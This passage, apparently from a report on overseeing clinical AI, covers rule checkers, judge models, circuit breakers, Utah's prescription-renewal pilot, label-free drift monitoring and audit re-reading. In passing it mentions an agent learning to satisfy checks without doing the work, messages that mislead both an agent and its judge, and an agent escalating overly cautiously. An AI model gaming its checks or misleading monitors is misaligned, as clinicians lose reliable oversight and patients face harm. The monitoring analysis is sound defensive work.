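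Missing prerequisites caused most of the shortfall in the synthetic set, where the checker caught 56.5% of them and 99% to 100% of the other faults. Every original already lacked a required pre-admission document, so the relevant check often flagged both the original and the altered version. Even so, removing another prerequisite changed the verdict from "revise" to a block in 95% of cases.

These figures don't show how many real errors the checker would catch. The researchers acknowledge that they derived the faults from the same gates that were supposed to detect them. No proposal in the test reached approval, partly because the records lacked forms and insurance details, so the test doesn't show how often the checker would let sound work through. Duke plans a trial on live wards, starting with a silent period in which clinicians label the errors that occur naturally.

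An agent's rules must also be compatible with one another. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing an agent's permissions in a standard file that software can read. One example file, written for a test environment rather than a clinic, governs an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Vital signs present, risk below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8 and no red-flag symptom |
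| Send to a person | A red-flag symptom, confidence below 0.8, any vital sign missing, or chest pain at age 65 or over |
| Deny | Any attempt to issue a diagnosis or a prescription |

These rules are incomplete and can overlap. Suppose a 50-year-old has all her vital signs recorded, no red flag, a confidence of 0.9 and a risk of 0.7. Her risk is too high for the first rule, and nothing in the second applies, so the agent has no instruction. A 70-year-old with chest pain and a risk of 0.3 could match both rules. Mavračić presents these as selected rules, and the full file may settle both cases. But the checks he lists for validating such a file cover its format, dates and required fields, not gaps or overlaps between rules. A hospital can find these by running every combination of conditions through the rules before the agent goes live.

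The rules also depend on facts that the agent may have supplied. If a patient writes "an elephant is sitting on me" and the agent does not record chest pain, the rule for older patients never applies. Mavračić also envisages agents that read and enforce their own file. This is weaker than using a separate gateway, because an agent that misunderstands the patient may also misapply the rule.

### A second language model as judge

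The main argument for using a second language model as a judge is that it can detect what the elephant or salt message implies. The arguments against are cost, speed and shared errors, since both models may classify the salt as a healthy choice. A message that misleads the agent, by accident or on purpose, can also mislead a judge that reads it. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues keep learned models out of the final verdict and have people write the rules, so that the checker cannot drift towards approving unsafe actions.

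Under the heaviest load in their tests, the rule check took a median of 13 milliseconds, while the agent's own model took 26.8 seconds. A judge model of similar size could add a comparable delay, which is acceptable for a repeat prescription request but not for a patient describing stroke symptoms.

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose controlling the cost with a chain of models, which would also spare clinicians the false alarms that a mid-priced model would otherwise send if it works as intended. Cheap models sort the cases, mid-priced models screen them for discrepancies, and the most expensive models judge only the doubtful or risky cases. People review the cases that remain.

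A hypothetical example shows the benefits and drawbacks of chaining two judges. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful, and each judge flags 90% of the harmful actions it examines and 10% of the harmless ones. The second judge examines only the actions the first flagged.

| | First judge only | First judge, then second |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a clinician must review | 1,080 | 180 |
| Harmful actions among them | 90 | 81 |
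| Harmful actions that take effect | 10 | 19 |

The second judge cuts the clinicians' work by five-sixths but nearly doubles the number of harmful actions that get through. It can't catch anything the first judge missed, however capable it is, so the first judge should flag actions readily, even if that causes many false alarms.

A hospital considering a judge needs to know the share of harmful errors it catches, its false-alarm rate and how often physicians agree with its verdicts, all measured on the same cases. The catch rate alone means little. For example, Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system, Sentinel Agents, that monitors messages between AI agents and intercepted all 162 attacks in one demonstration. Its developers tested no harmless messages, so a program that blocked every message would have had the same catch rate.

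### Circuit breakers

When there are signs of trouble, a circuit breaker reduces what an agent may do. *ClinGuard* defines three levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent drafts actions that nobody carries out. At level 1, a person approves each action. At level 2, the agent acts alone, but only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. If problems accumulate, the breaker lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people.

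Some signals, such as a failed delivery or a cluster of blocked proposals, should lower the level within seconds. Others, such as a growing difference between patient groups, emerge more slowly, so the design tracks them with CUSUM, the running total that FDA's scientists applied to X-rays. The breaker also responds if the checker begins to approve everything when nobody has recently changed the rules, because the checker may have failed or the agent may have learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work.

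In the bench test, the breaker for blocked proposals took about half a millisecond to act, not counting the time needed to notice the problem. Suppose an agent makes 50 proposals a day and the checker normally blocks one. If a faulty update raises this to three a day, the hospital may need several days to distinguish the change from chance.

The table below shows how each check would probably respond to four invented errors. The entries are judgements based on how the checks work, not test results.

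| Error | Fixed rule | Language-model judge | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose ten times too high | Catches it if the rules include a dose limit | Probably catches it | No help with a single case |
| Potassium from a salt substitute | Misses it unless the record has a field for it | May catch it | No help with a single case |
| An update makes the agent stop asking about pregnancy | Catches it if the answer is compulsory | May catch it | Limits the harm once blocked proposals accumulate |
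| A drug interaction that both models get wrong | Catches it if the interaction is on the list | Misses it | Responds only if harm to patients comes to light |

An agent that changes medication needs at least a rule check and a way to judge the conversation, because each catches errors that the other tends to miss. The breaker limits how long a repeated error can continue.

### Utah's prescription renewals

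Utah has gone further than these designs by letting companies test prescribing agents on real patients. In January 2026, it launched a pilot in which an agent from Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. The Associated Press (2026), in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have blocked the pilot and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

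The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's agent renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days from a fixed list of about 190 drugs. The agent may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the agent accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with the decisions they reviewed. The state can act as a kind of circuit breaker by ending the agreement at any time, but it relies largely on these monthly reports to decide when to do so.

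Accounts of the review thresholds in Utah's pilot differ. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewals go out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. With 20 classes, for example, Becker's version would require 5,000 checks before the agent acted alone on all of them. If 250 checks found no harmful renewals, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

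The agent had not reached that point in the latest published accounts. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in its first phase after seven months, with physicians in the loop. The published results therefore come from a supervised agent. In the second phase, Doctronic plans to have physicians check 10% of cases.

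In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician raises agreement to 97%. However, no second physician checked the renewals that the first had accepted, so the second review could only raise the figure.

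The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a new symptom, the physician would not have seen it either, so both could approve the same unsafe renewal. Access to the patient's full record would reduce that risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to make that access a condition of the pilot. The results are also weaker because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

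The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save work, but unless the agent gets better at distinguishing warranted escalations from overly cautious ones, it would also approve some requests that physicians thought it was right to refer. *Policy Cards* sets a target that clinicians judge 90% of escalations warranted. An agent can meet such a target by escalating less, so the target needs a matching limit on the dangerous cases the agent fails to escalate.

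About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents and said that disagreements between the agent and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot but later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

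Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, even after reaching a set number of cases.

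The third company, Nolla Health, has an agent that writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 patients in weekly batches afterwards. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. The licensing board chose the physician who oversees these reviews. The most likely harm from these drugs is skin irritation, so a monthly check may be soon enough. It would be too late for spironolactone, which can cause a dangerous rise in potassium within days.

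## Detecting drift across many patients without labels

The checks described so far examine one image, answer or action at a time, but some faults show up only across many cases. If a software update makes an X-ray product slightly less likely to flag fluid in the lungs, each report looks ordinary, but over a month the share of images flagged for fluid falls. A stream monitor can detect such changes without labels by comparing recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period.

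### Comparing two batches of cases

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of cases differ more than chance would explain. An engineer first reduces each case to a list of numbers. For an image, these may be the primary model's scores or features from a neural network, like those used in the detectors that screen single inputs.

A common measure of the gap between two batches is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity score that is 1 for two identical cases and approaches 0 as they become less alike:

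MMD² = (average similarity within the reference batch) + (average similarity within the recent batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

If nothing has changed, a recent case resembles the reference cases about as much as it resembles other recent ones, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one group, 0.62 within the other, and 0.55 between the two, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

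Chance alone would also produce some gap. To find out how much, the software pools both batches, repeatedly shuffles the cases into two random groups and recomputes MMD² each time. If 19 of 999 shuffles give a gap of at least 0.12, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2%. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a limit, usually 5%. A hospital that ran this test every week on unchanged data would still expect two or three false alarms a year.

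### X-rays from the first COVID-19 wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. Their primary model was a research network that looked for 14 findings. They ran MMD tests on 512 image features from an autoencoder, on the model's 14 outputs, and on the two combined.

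To look for drift during the pandemic, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between them, and then moved both periods forward. The joint test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC for separating images with a finding from those without barely changed.

A stable AUROC doesn't prove that every patient's result was as reliable as before. AUROC measures ranking, so it can stay level even when a fixed threshold is no longer suitable for the patients. Kore and colleagues also averaged it over the findings. When they changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings moved more. Their labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the software's accuracy can also drift. They therefore recommend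 treating a drift alarm as a reason to obtain labels and measure accuracy again.

Because the reference period moves, the test may never detect a gradual decline. If image quality drops a little each month, every month will look much like the one two months before. A fixed reference period would avoid this, but it would keep raising alarms about a harmless change that the hospital has already investigated.

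Drift was much easier to detect with larger samples. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a growing share of the recent batch with male patients. With 500 images in each batch, the p-value never fell below 10%, even when they replaced half the batch, but with 4,000 it fell below 5% once they had replaced 40%. If half the patients were originally men, replacing 40% of the batch would raise the share of men to 70%, which a hospital could see from its admission records without any test.

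Small hospitals would take a long time to collect 4,000 images. The five sites in the NHS trial of Annalise CXR together took about 173 chest X-rays a day, so they would need just over three weeks to collect that many. A single site with average volume would need nearly four months.

Testing a longer period all at once can also hide a brief shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to run an MMD test on the outputs of a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The test found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period, but moving a 14-day window through the same records revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

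The test's sensitivity also depended on the kind of patient added. The joint test in Mississauga detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, which raised their share from 6% to about 11%. It detected extra patients aged 65 and over only when the addition reached 30%, which raised their share from 62% to 73%. Rare groups might be easier to detect because the same addition changes their share more in proportion, but that wouldn't explain why the test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the largest class of patient, than extra outpatients. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern. A hospital can't assume that a monitor that quickly detects one kind of change will quickly detect another.

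### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

CUSUM, the running total that FDA's scientists applied to daily averages, accumulates evidence from case to case instead of testing each batch separately. Zamzmi and colleagues note that window-based methods tend to be worse at detecting small, gradual changes.

For a product that answers "positive" or "negative", each new answer adds a step to the total:

Step = ln(probability of this answer if the rate has changed ÷ probability if it has not)

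Suppose a product normally reports fluid in the lungs on 10% of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a positive answer have doubled. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is a rate of 2 in 11, or 18.2%. Each positive answer adds ln(18.2/10), or +0.598, to the chart's running total, and each negative answer adds ln(81.8/90), or −0.095. If the total falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero.

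While the true rate stays at 10%, the average step is 0.1 × 0.598 − 0.9 × 0.095, or −0.026, so the total keeps returning to zero. When the rate reaches 18.2%, the average step becomes +0.031. At that pace, the total would take roughly 100 cases to reach an alarm limit of 3 (3 ÷ 0.031), but the alarm comes about a quarter sooner on average because the total cannot fall below zero.

The same calculation for other changes gives very different delays.

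| Change in the rate of positive answers | Step for a positive | Step for a negative | Average step after the change | Cases to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 18.2% (odds doubled) | +0.598 | −0.095 | +0.031 | About 100 |
| 10% to 5.3% (odds halved) | −0.642 | +0.051 | +0.015 | About 200 |
| 1% to 2.0% (odds doubled) | +0.683 | −0.010 | +0.004 | About 800 |

When the odds of a positive answer halve, the change takes twice as long to detect as when they double. This delay is a problem for software that clears normal images, because a fall in positive answers may mean that it has started to miss disease. Changes take even longer to detect when the finding is rare.

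A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the aim as keeping false alarms below a chosen rate while making the delay as short as possible. In the first row of the table, a limit of 3 would produce a false alarm roughly once in 800 unchanged cases. Raising the limit to 5 would cut that to about one in 7,000, but the total would take about 160 cases to reach the limit instead of 100.

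Engineers can also combine the two methods. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* computes the MMD between the cough recordings in the development data and later recordings, then runs a CUSUM on the changes in that distance.

### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that tracks the inputs, outputs and users of AI products. The researchers tested it at two NHS sites by running two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. The images stayed in each hospital, and only summary results went to a shared dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image arrived. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

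To monitor inputs, FAMOS reduced each image to 27 numbers and measured its distance from the average with Hotelling's T², which for a single image is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real quality problems, but their breakdown covers 66 images, not 78. It lists 43 with poor positioning, 16 with implants or medical devices and 12 with artefacts, with some images in more than one category.

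The method largely determined in advance how many images would be flagged, so we can infer little about the images from that number. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the same 898 images and found the distance that 90% of each resample fell below. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of those 1,000 distances. Such a limit must lie slightly above the distance that 90% of the original images fall below, so it will flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. It flagged 8.7% of these images, and would have flagged a similar share if all the X-rays had been flawless or half had been blurred.

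The quality problems among the flagged images are also hard to interpret without a count of such problems in the other 820. The sampling plan sought images with artefacts, so the unflagged ones may have contained many too. To detect drift, a hospital would have to keep the limit fixed and watch whether the share of new images above it rises.

To monitor the outputs, the researchers ran two CUSUM charts for each finding each product could report, one to detect a doubling of the odds and one to detect a halving. They adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex. For example, if a product usually reports a finding in 30% of patients of the same age and sex, a positive answer adds 0.431 to the total instead of the 0.598 in the earlier calculation, because it is less surprising.

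Four charts signalled. One product reported more diffuse upper airspace opacity than expected, but less aortic arch calcification and fewer unfolded aortas. The other reported more masses in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Neither supplier had updated its product during the study.

Some or all of these signals may be due to chance. The researchers set the limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and they acknowledge making no correction for running many charts. If each product reported 20 findings, for example, there would be 80 charts, and about four false alarms would be expected. The usual remedy is to make each limit stricter, but this delays the detection of real changes. A hospital could instead chart only the few findings for which a missed change would do the most harm.

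The third part of FAMOS tracked how often human readers accepted the products' answers. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 images over ten sessions in three months. At the first site, where experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, agreement showed no trend. At the second site, senior trainee radiologists did the reviews alongside their clinical duties, and agreement rose from about 70% to a little over 80%.

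This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, or it could equally mean that the readers had learned when the product was right. Luis and colleagues note that the two can't be told apart without labels. The trend also varied between readers. One agreed more over time, another agreed less, and none crossed the limits on an individual chart. Under high autonomy, a hospital would also lose this signal for the cleared images.

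The results for inputs and outputs come from the first site only, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late. In live use, the same setting would delete the data needed to investigate a slow decline, which may take months to notice. Before the monitor goes live, a hospital should decide how long to keep the monitor's records.

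Monitoring several hospitals together can hide a change at one of them. If the rate of positive answers doubles from 10% to 20% at one of ten equally busy hospitals, the combined rate rises only to 11%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), from the imaging company Quibim, simulated a network of hospitals and compared a separate monitor for each with one central monitor. The separate monitors did better by 1.4% to 10.3% on the F1 score, which combines the share of changes caught with the share of alarms that were right. Where a hospital had no reference data, the best method reached an F1 score of 74.3%.

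### Why a change in inputs may be harmless

Much of what a neural network computes has no effect on its output. Suppose its final layer calculates a score as 2*a* − *b* from two features, *a* and *b*. If a new scanner raises *a* by 1 and *b* by 2 on every image, the score stays the same even though both features have shifted.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in two real chest X-ray networks. In each network, 1,024 features fed the five outputs under study, so the features could move in 1,019 independent directions without changing those outputs. In six experiments that shifted the features along such directions, an MMD test on the features raised an alarm every time, while an MMD test on the outputs raised none.

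They also distorted the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. The change in the average output probability best predicted how much the accuracy of the probabilities would fall, while the size of the shift in features predicted this no better than a simple average. But a feature measure best predicted the loss of ranking ability, so an output test alone isn't enough. The distortions were artificial, and neither network met the study's minimum standard of accuracy, so these results are better evidence about what the tests measure than about how they would perform in a hospital.

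Subasri and colleagues found both harmless and harmful changes in real records. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the model's outputs showed no shift. At another hospital, the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed. The output test detected both changes, and the model became worse at ranking several groups of patients by risk. Among patients with respiratory disease, AUROC fell by 12 percentage points. A monitor that tracked only the laboratory's equipment list would have flagged the troponin change and missed the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing.

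### D3M: using disagreement to ignore harmless shifts

Disagreement between models can help separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M, which compares the primary model with many slightly different versions of it. As with a deep ensemble, agreement suggests that the training data are enough to determine the answer for the new patients, so the shift is probably harmless.

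The method has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer builds the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The model's official answer comes from the average.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores. For each set, the software counts the share of cases on which it differs from the official answers, and it keeps the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
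3. **Deploy.** The hospital computes the same figure for a batch of new cases. An alarm follows if it exceeds, for example, 95% of the calibration figures.

Suppose each batch has 200 patients, and the largest disagreement was below 24 patients in 95% of calibration batches. A month's batch with many more young patients might have a largest disagreement of 20, which would not raise an alarm, while one with many patients over 85 might reach 38, and the hospital would investigate.

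Unlike most other methods, D3M needs no training data at the hospital, which avoids a privacy problem. But only the supplier can add the special final layer. The alternative versions also share every earlier layer of the network, so if those layers discard the information about a faint nodule, the nodule can't make their predictions differ.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that gives yes-or-no answers. They assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so the guarantees do not cover concept shift. If a shift does not increase the greatest possible disagreement among models that were accurate on familiar cases, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen limit, given enough training data. If the shift does increase that disagreement, the monitor detects the shift with high probability, given enough new cases.

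The monitor can also fail at any sample size. If the primary model was poorly trained, the alternative versions may already disagree so much on familiar cases that a harmful shift cannot raise the maximum disagreement. The detection rate is then barely higher than the false-alarm rate. A more accurate primary model reduces this risk.

Disagreement is weaker evidence of lower accuracy than the paper suggests. According to the paper, a rise in disagreement proves that accuracy has fallen if the rise is at least twice the size of the shift, defined as the largest change in any group's share of patients. But the patients on whom two models disagree are themselves a group, so their share cannot grow by more than the size of the shift, and no real shift can meet the condition. An alarm from D3M is therefore evidence of uncertainty about the new patients, but the model's answers for them may still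 be right.

The tests on medical data covered shifts that were known to reduce accuracy. For heart disease, the model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. For cancer in lymph nodes, the new tissue images came from a different hospital.

| New cases in the batch | Heart disease: shifts detected | Lymph nodes: shifts detected |
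|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs at the smaller batch sizes. With 50 patients, two rival methods did better, at 82% and 98%.

These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues excluded runs in which the monitor raised alarms on 10% or more of familiar batches, and repeated the experiment until they had ten acceptable runs. A hospital could apply the same check before deployment. But the researchers also chose settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shift, which a hospital could not do because it doesn't know what the next shift will be.

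The most relevant test used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. Over several years, the patient population changed but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods. A second experiment used a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell sharply, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

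### When accuracy falls but nothing looks different

Pure concept shift, as in the earlier example of a safer surgical technique, leaves the inputs unchanged. The model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so they stay the same too, and no statistical method can detect the shift without labels.

Less extreme cases are nearly as hard to detect. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually altered the simulated patients of a mental health classifier. The share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. One monitor compared 22 features at every step and raised occasional alarms, but these began before the drift did and were unrelated to its size.

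A monitor with labels did detect the fall, but how soon depended on how quickly the labels arrived. With immediate labels, it signalled soon after performance began to drop. A one-week label delay delayed the signal by several simulation steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it did not signal before the simulation ended.

The large number of images that an autonomous X-ray product flags can also hide a rise in misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 11% of whom had an abnormal image, ChestLink flagged 75% of the images and missed 10 abnormal ones. If a fault cut its sensitivity from 99% to 90%, it would miss about 110, but the share flagged would fall only to 74%. Even a CUSUM chart designed to detect that change, with a limit of 3, would need about 10,000 patients to raise an alarm. By then, the product would have cleared about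 100 more abnormal images than it would have without the fault.

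## Measuring true accuracy by re-reading a sample of cases

In the example of a fault that cut ChestLink's sensitivity from 99% to 90%, a chart of the software's answers needed about 10,000 patients to raise an alarm. Radiologists could have found the fault much sooner by re-reading a random sample of the images that the software cleared. About 0.4% of those images were abnormal before the fault and about 4% afterwards. A sample of 100 would include three or more abnormal images about 79% of the time after the fault, but less than 1% of the time before it.

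Re-reading a sample of cases supplies the labels needed to measure true accuracy. A label-free alarm shows only that something has changed. To estimate an error rate without labels, a monitor has to rely on an assumption about the primary model, for example that its confidence scores are calibrated. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that such assumptions are difficult to check.

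Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. All 17 have a person in the loop. From weekly counts, the team found that two algorithms had stopped receiving images, one of them because the description attached to the scans had changed. But when an algorithm runs normally and marks the wrong region, the team still relies on a person to notice, and often learns of the error from a ticket filed by a member of staff.

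Under high autonomy, an audit sample has to replace that person. It also lets hospitals recover the accuracy figures they lose when they lose discrepancy audits. Suppose the software flags 7,500 of 10,000 images and radiologists find that 1,090 of those are abnormal. If an audit shows that about 0.4% of the 2,500 cleared images are abnormal, the software missed about 10, and its sensitivity is about 1,090 out of 1,100, or 99.1%.

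### How many images to re-read

The sample has to be large because misses are rare. If p₀ is the acceptable miss rate among cleared images and p₁ is the rate the hospital wants to detect, the usual approximation for the number of re-reads is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which checks only for a rise. The 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power).

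| Rise in the miss rate | Re-reads | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | About 240 | 7 weeks |
| 0.5% to 1% | About 1,600 | 320 days |
| 0.25% to 0.5% | About 3,200 | 640 days |
| 0.5% to 0.75% | About 5,700 | Just over 3 years |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of re-reads needed, because misses come in whole numbers. With 1,600 re-reads, the hospital expects 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, it must set the alarm threshold at 14 misses, which gives it about a 73% chance of detecting the rise. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,800 re-reads.

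In the NHS trial of Annalise CXR, the software cleared about 34 images a day across five sites, or nearly 11,000 over 320 days. At that volume, a miss rate of 1% instead of 0.5% would give about 54 more patients a wrong report. The average site cleared only about seven images a day, so its radiologists would need almost eight months to reach 1,600 even if they re-read every one. Re-reading every image would also largely defeat the purpose of the software. At small sites, a random audit can catch a serious fault within weeks or months, but detecting a doubling from a low miss rate will take most of a year, however many images the radiologists re-read.

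As with Utah's first 250 prescription checks, finding no misses in a sample doesn't rule out a low miss rate. After 300 re-reads with no miss, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no misses about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The experts make mistakes too. An expert who spots 80% of the missed abnormalities would measure a true miss rate of 0.5% as 0.4%. False calls distort the estimate more. If the same expert also calls 1% of normal images abnormal, the measured rate rises to about 1.4%, and most of the apparent misses are the expert's own errors. A second expert should therefore check each apparent miss. Mixing some flagged images into the sample also helps, because the experts then don't know what the software decided.

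Re-reading cases also has some side benefits. Nash and colleagues suggest that trainees could give second reports on images the AI has classified as normal, and that reading a random share of such images could help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees' readings are less reliable labels, though, so consultants would need to do more checking in an audit that used them.

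### Re-reading doubtful cases more often

A hospital can estimate accuracy more precisely from the same number of re-reads if it oversamples the cases its monitor flags as doubtful and corrects for the oversampling afterwards. For example, if the software clears 10,000 images and the monitor flags 1,000 of them, the hospital would re-read a larger share of those 1,000 than of the other 9,000.

| | Cleared images | Re-read | Misses found | Images each re-read represents | Estimated misses |
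|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor doubts | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Monitor accepts | 9,000 | 400 | 1 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 7 | | 52.5 |

The weighted estimate is 52.5 misses in 10,000, or about 0.5%. Dividing 7 by 600 without the weights would give 1.2%, more than twice as high.

Hospitals are tempted to skip the lower row. If experts re-read only the doubted images, they would find about 30 misses, correct them and perhaps conclude that the monitor had dealt with the problem. The audit would not reveal the other 22 or so misses, which are silent failures. That estimate of 22 depends on a single miss in 400 images, so the true rate among accepted images could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.4%.

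*SynthAVE* (2026) describes labels that language models produced for online shopping products. Expert review of the 11% of labels on which the checks disagreed cut the estimated overall error rate from 9.5% to 2.1%. The remaining errors were all in labels on which the checks had agreed, and the project could estimate their rate only because an expert had sampled those labels too. The estimate assumes that this one expert was always right.

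*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) refines the method by dividing the cases into groups, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and favouring cases with suspicious scores within each group. Each result is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. On handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 chosen at random.

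That is close to a best case. On a small breast cancer data set, the gain was 1.65 times, and sampling suspicious scores more often without using the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. The gain depends on how well suspicion predicts errors, and Stanford's monitor for brain bleeds caught only about a fifth of the missed bleeds. The correction also works only if every case has some chance of being selected, and most cases have no chance if only flagged cases are audited.

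### Separate tests for changed data and lost accuracy

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as two separate questions, each with its own statistical test and a stated error rate. The data test can be a two-sample test such as MMD. If M₀ is the model's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance now, there are two ways to test for a loss:

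- **Deviation test:** has performance fallen by more than a tolerated margin, so that M₀ − M₁ > τ?
- **Specification test:** has performance fallen below a fixed minimum?

The deviation test and the fixed minimum can disagree. Suppose a hospital tolerates a fall of half a percentage point in the share of cleared images that are truly normal, and sets a minimum of 99%. A product that slips from 99.8% to 99.1% fails the deviation test but meets the minimum, while one that slips from 99.2% to 98.9% passes the deviation test but falls below the minimum. A hospital needs both, because the fixed minimum protects patients and the deviation test gives an early sign that something has broken.

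A further test examines which patients the errors affect, because average accuracy may stay the same if misses become rarer in men and more common in women. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose comparing the joint distribution of patient characteristics and answer correctness, although identifying the affected group from few labels remains an open problem.

Their scheme tests performance after a significant change in the data. This order depends on the data stage including a test for concept shift, which needs labels and which a busy hospital could easily drop. If the hospital ran only the label-free tests and checked performance when one of them raised an alarm, a shift that left the inputs unchanged would never trigger the check. The random audit should therefore run all the time.

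To reduce the number of labels needed from experts, Dolin and colleagues suggest having them read only the most informative cases, using substitute labels such as billing codes, and checking results as they accumulate. Their position paper proposes these as research directions and reports no hospital trial of the whole scheme.

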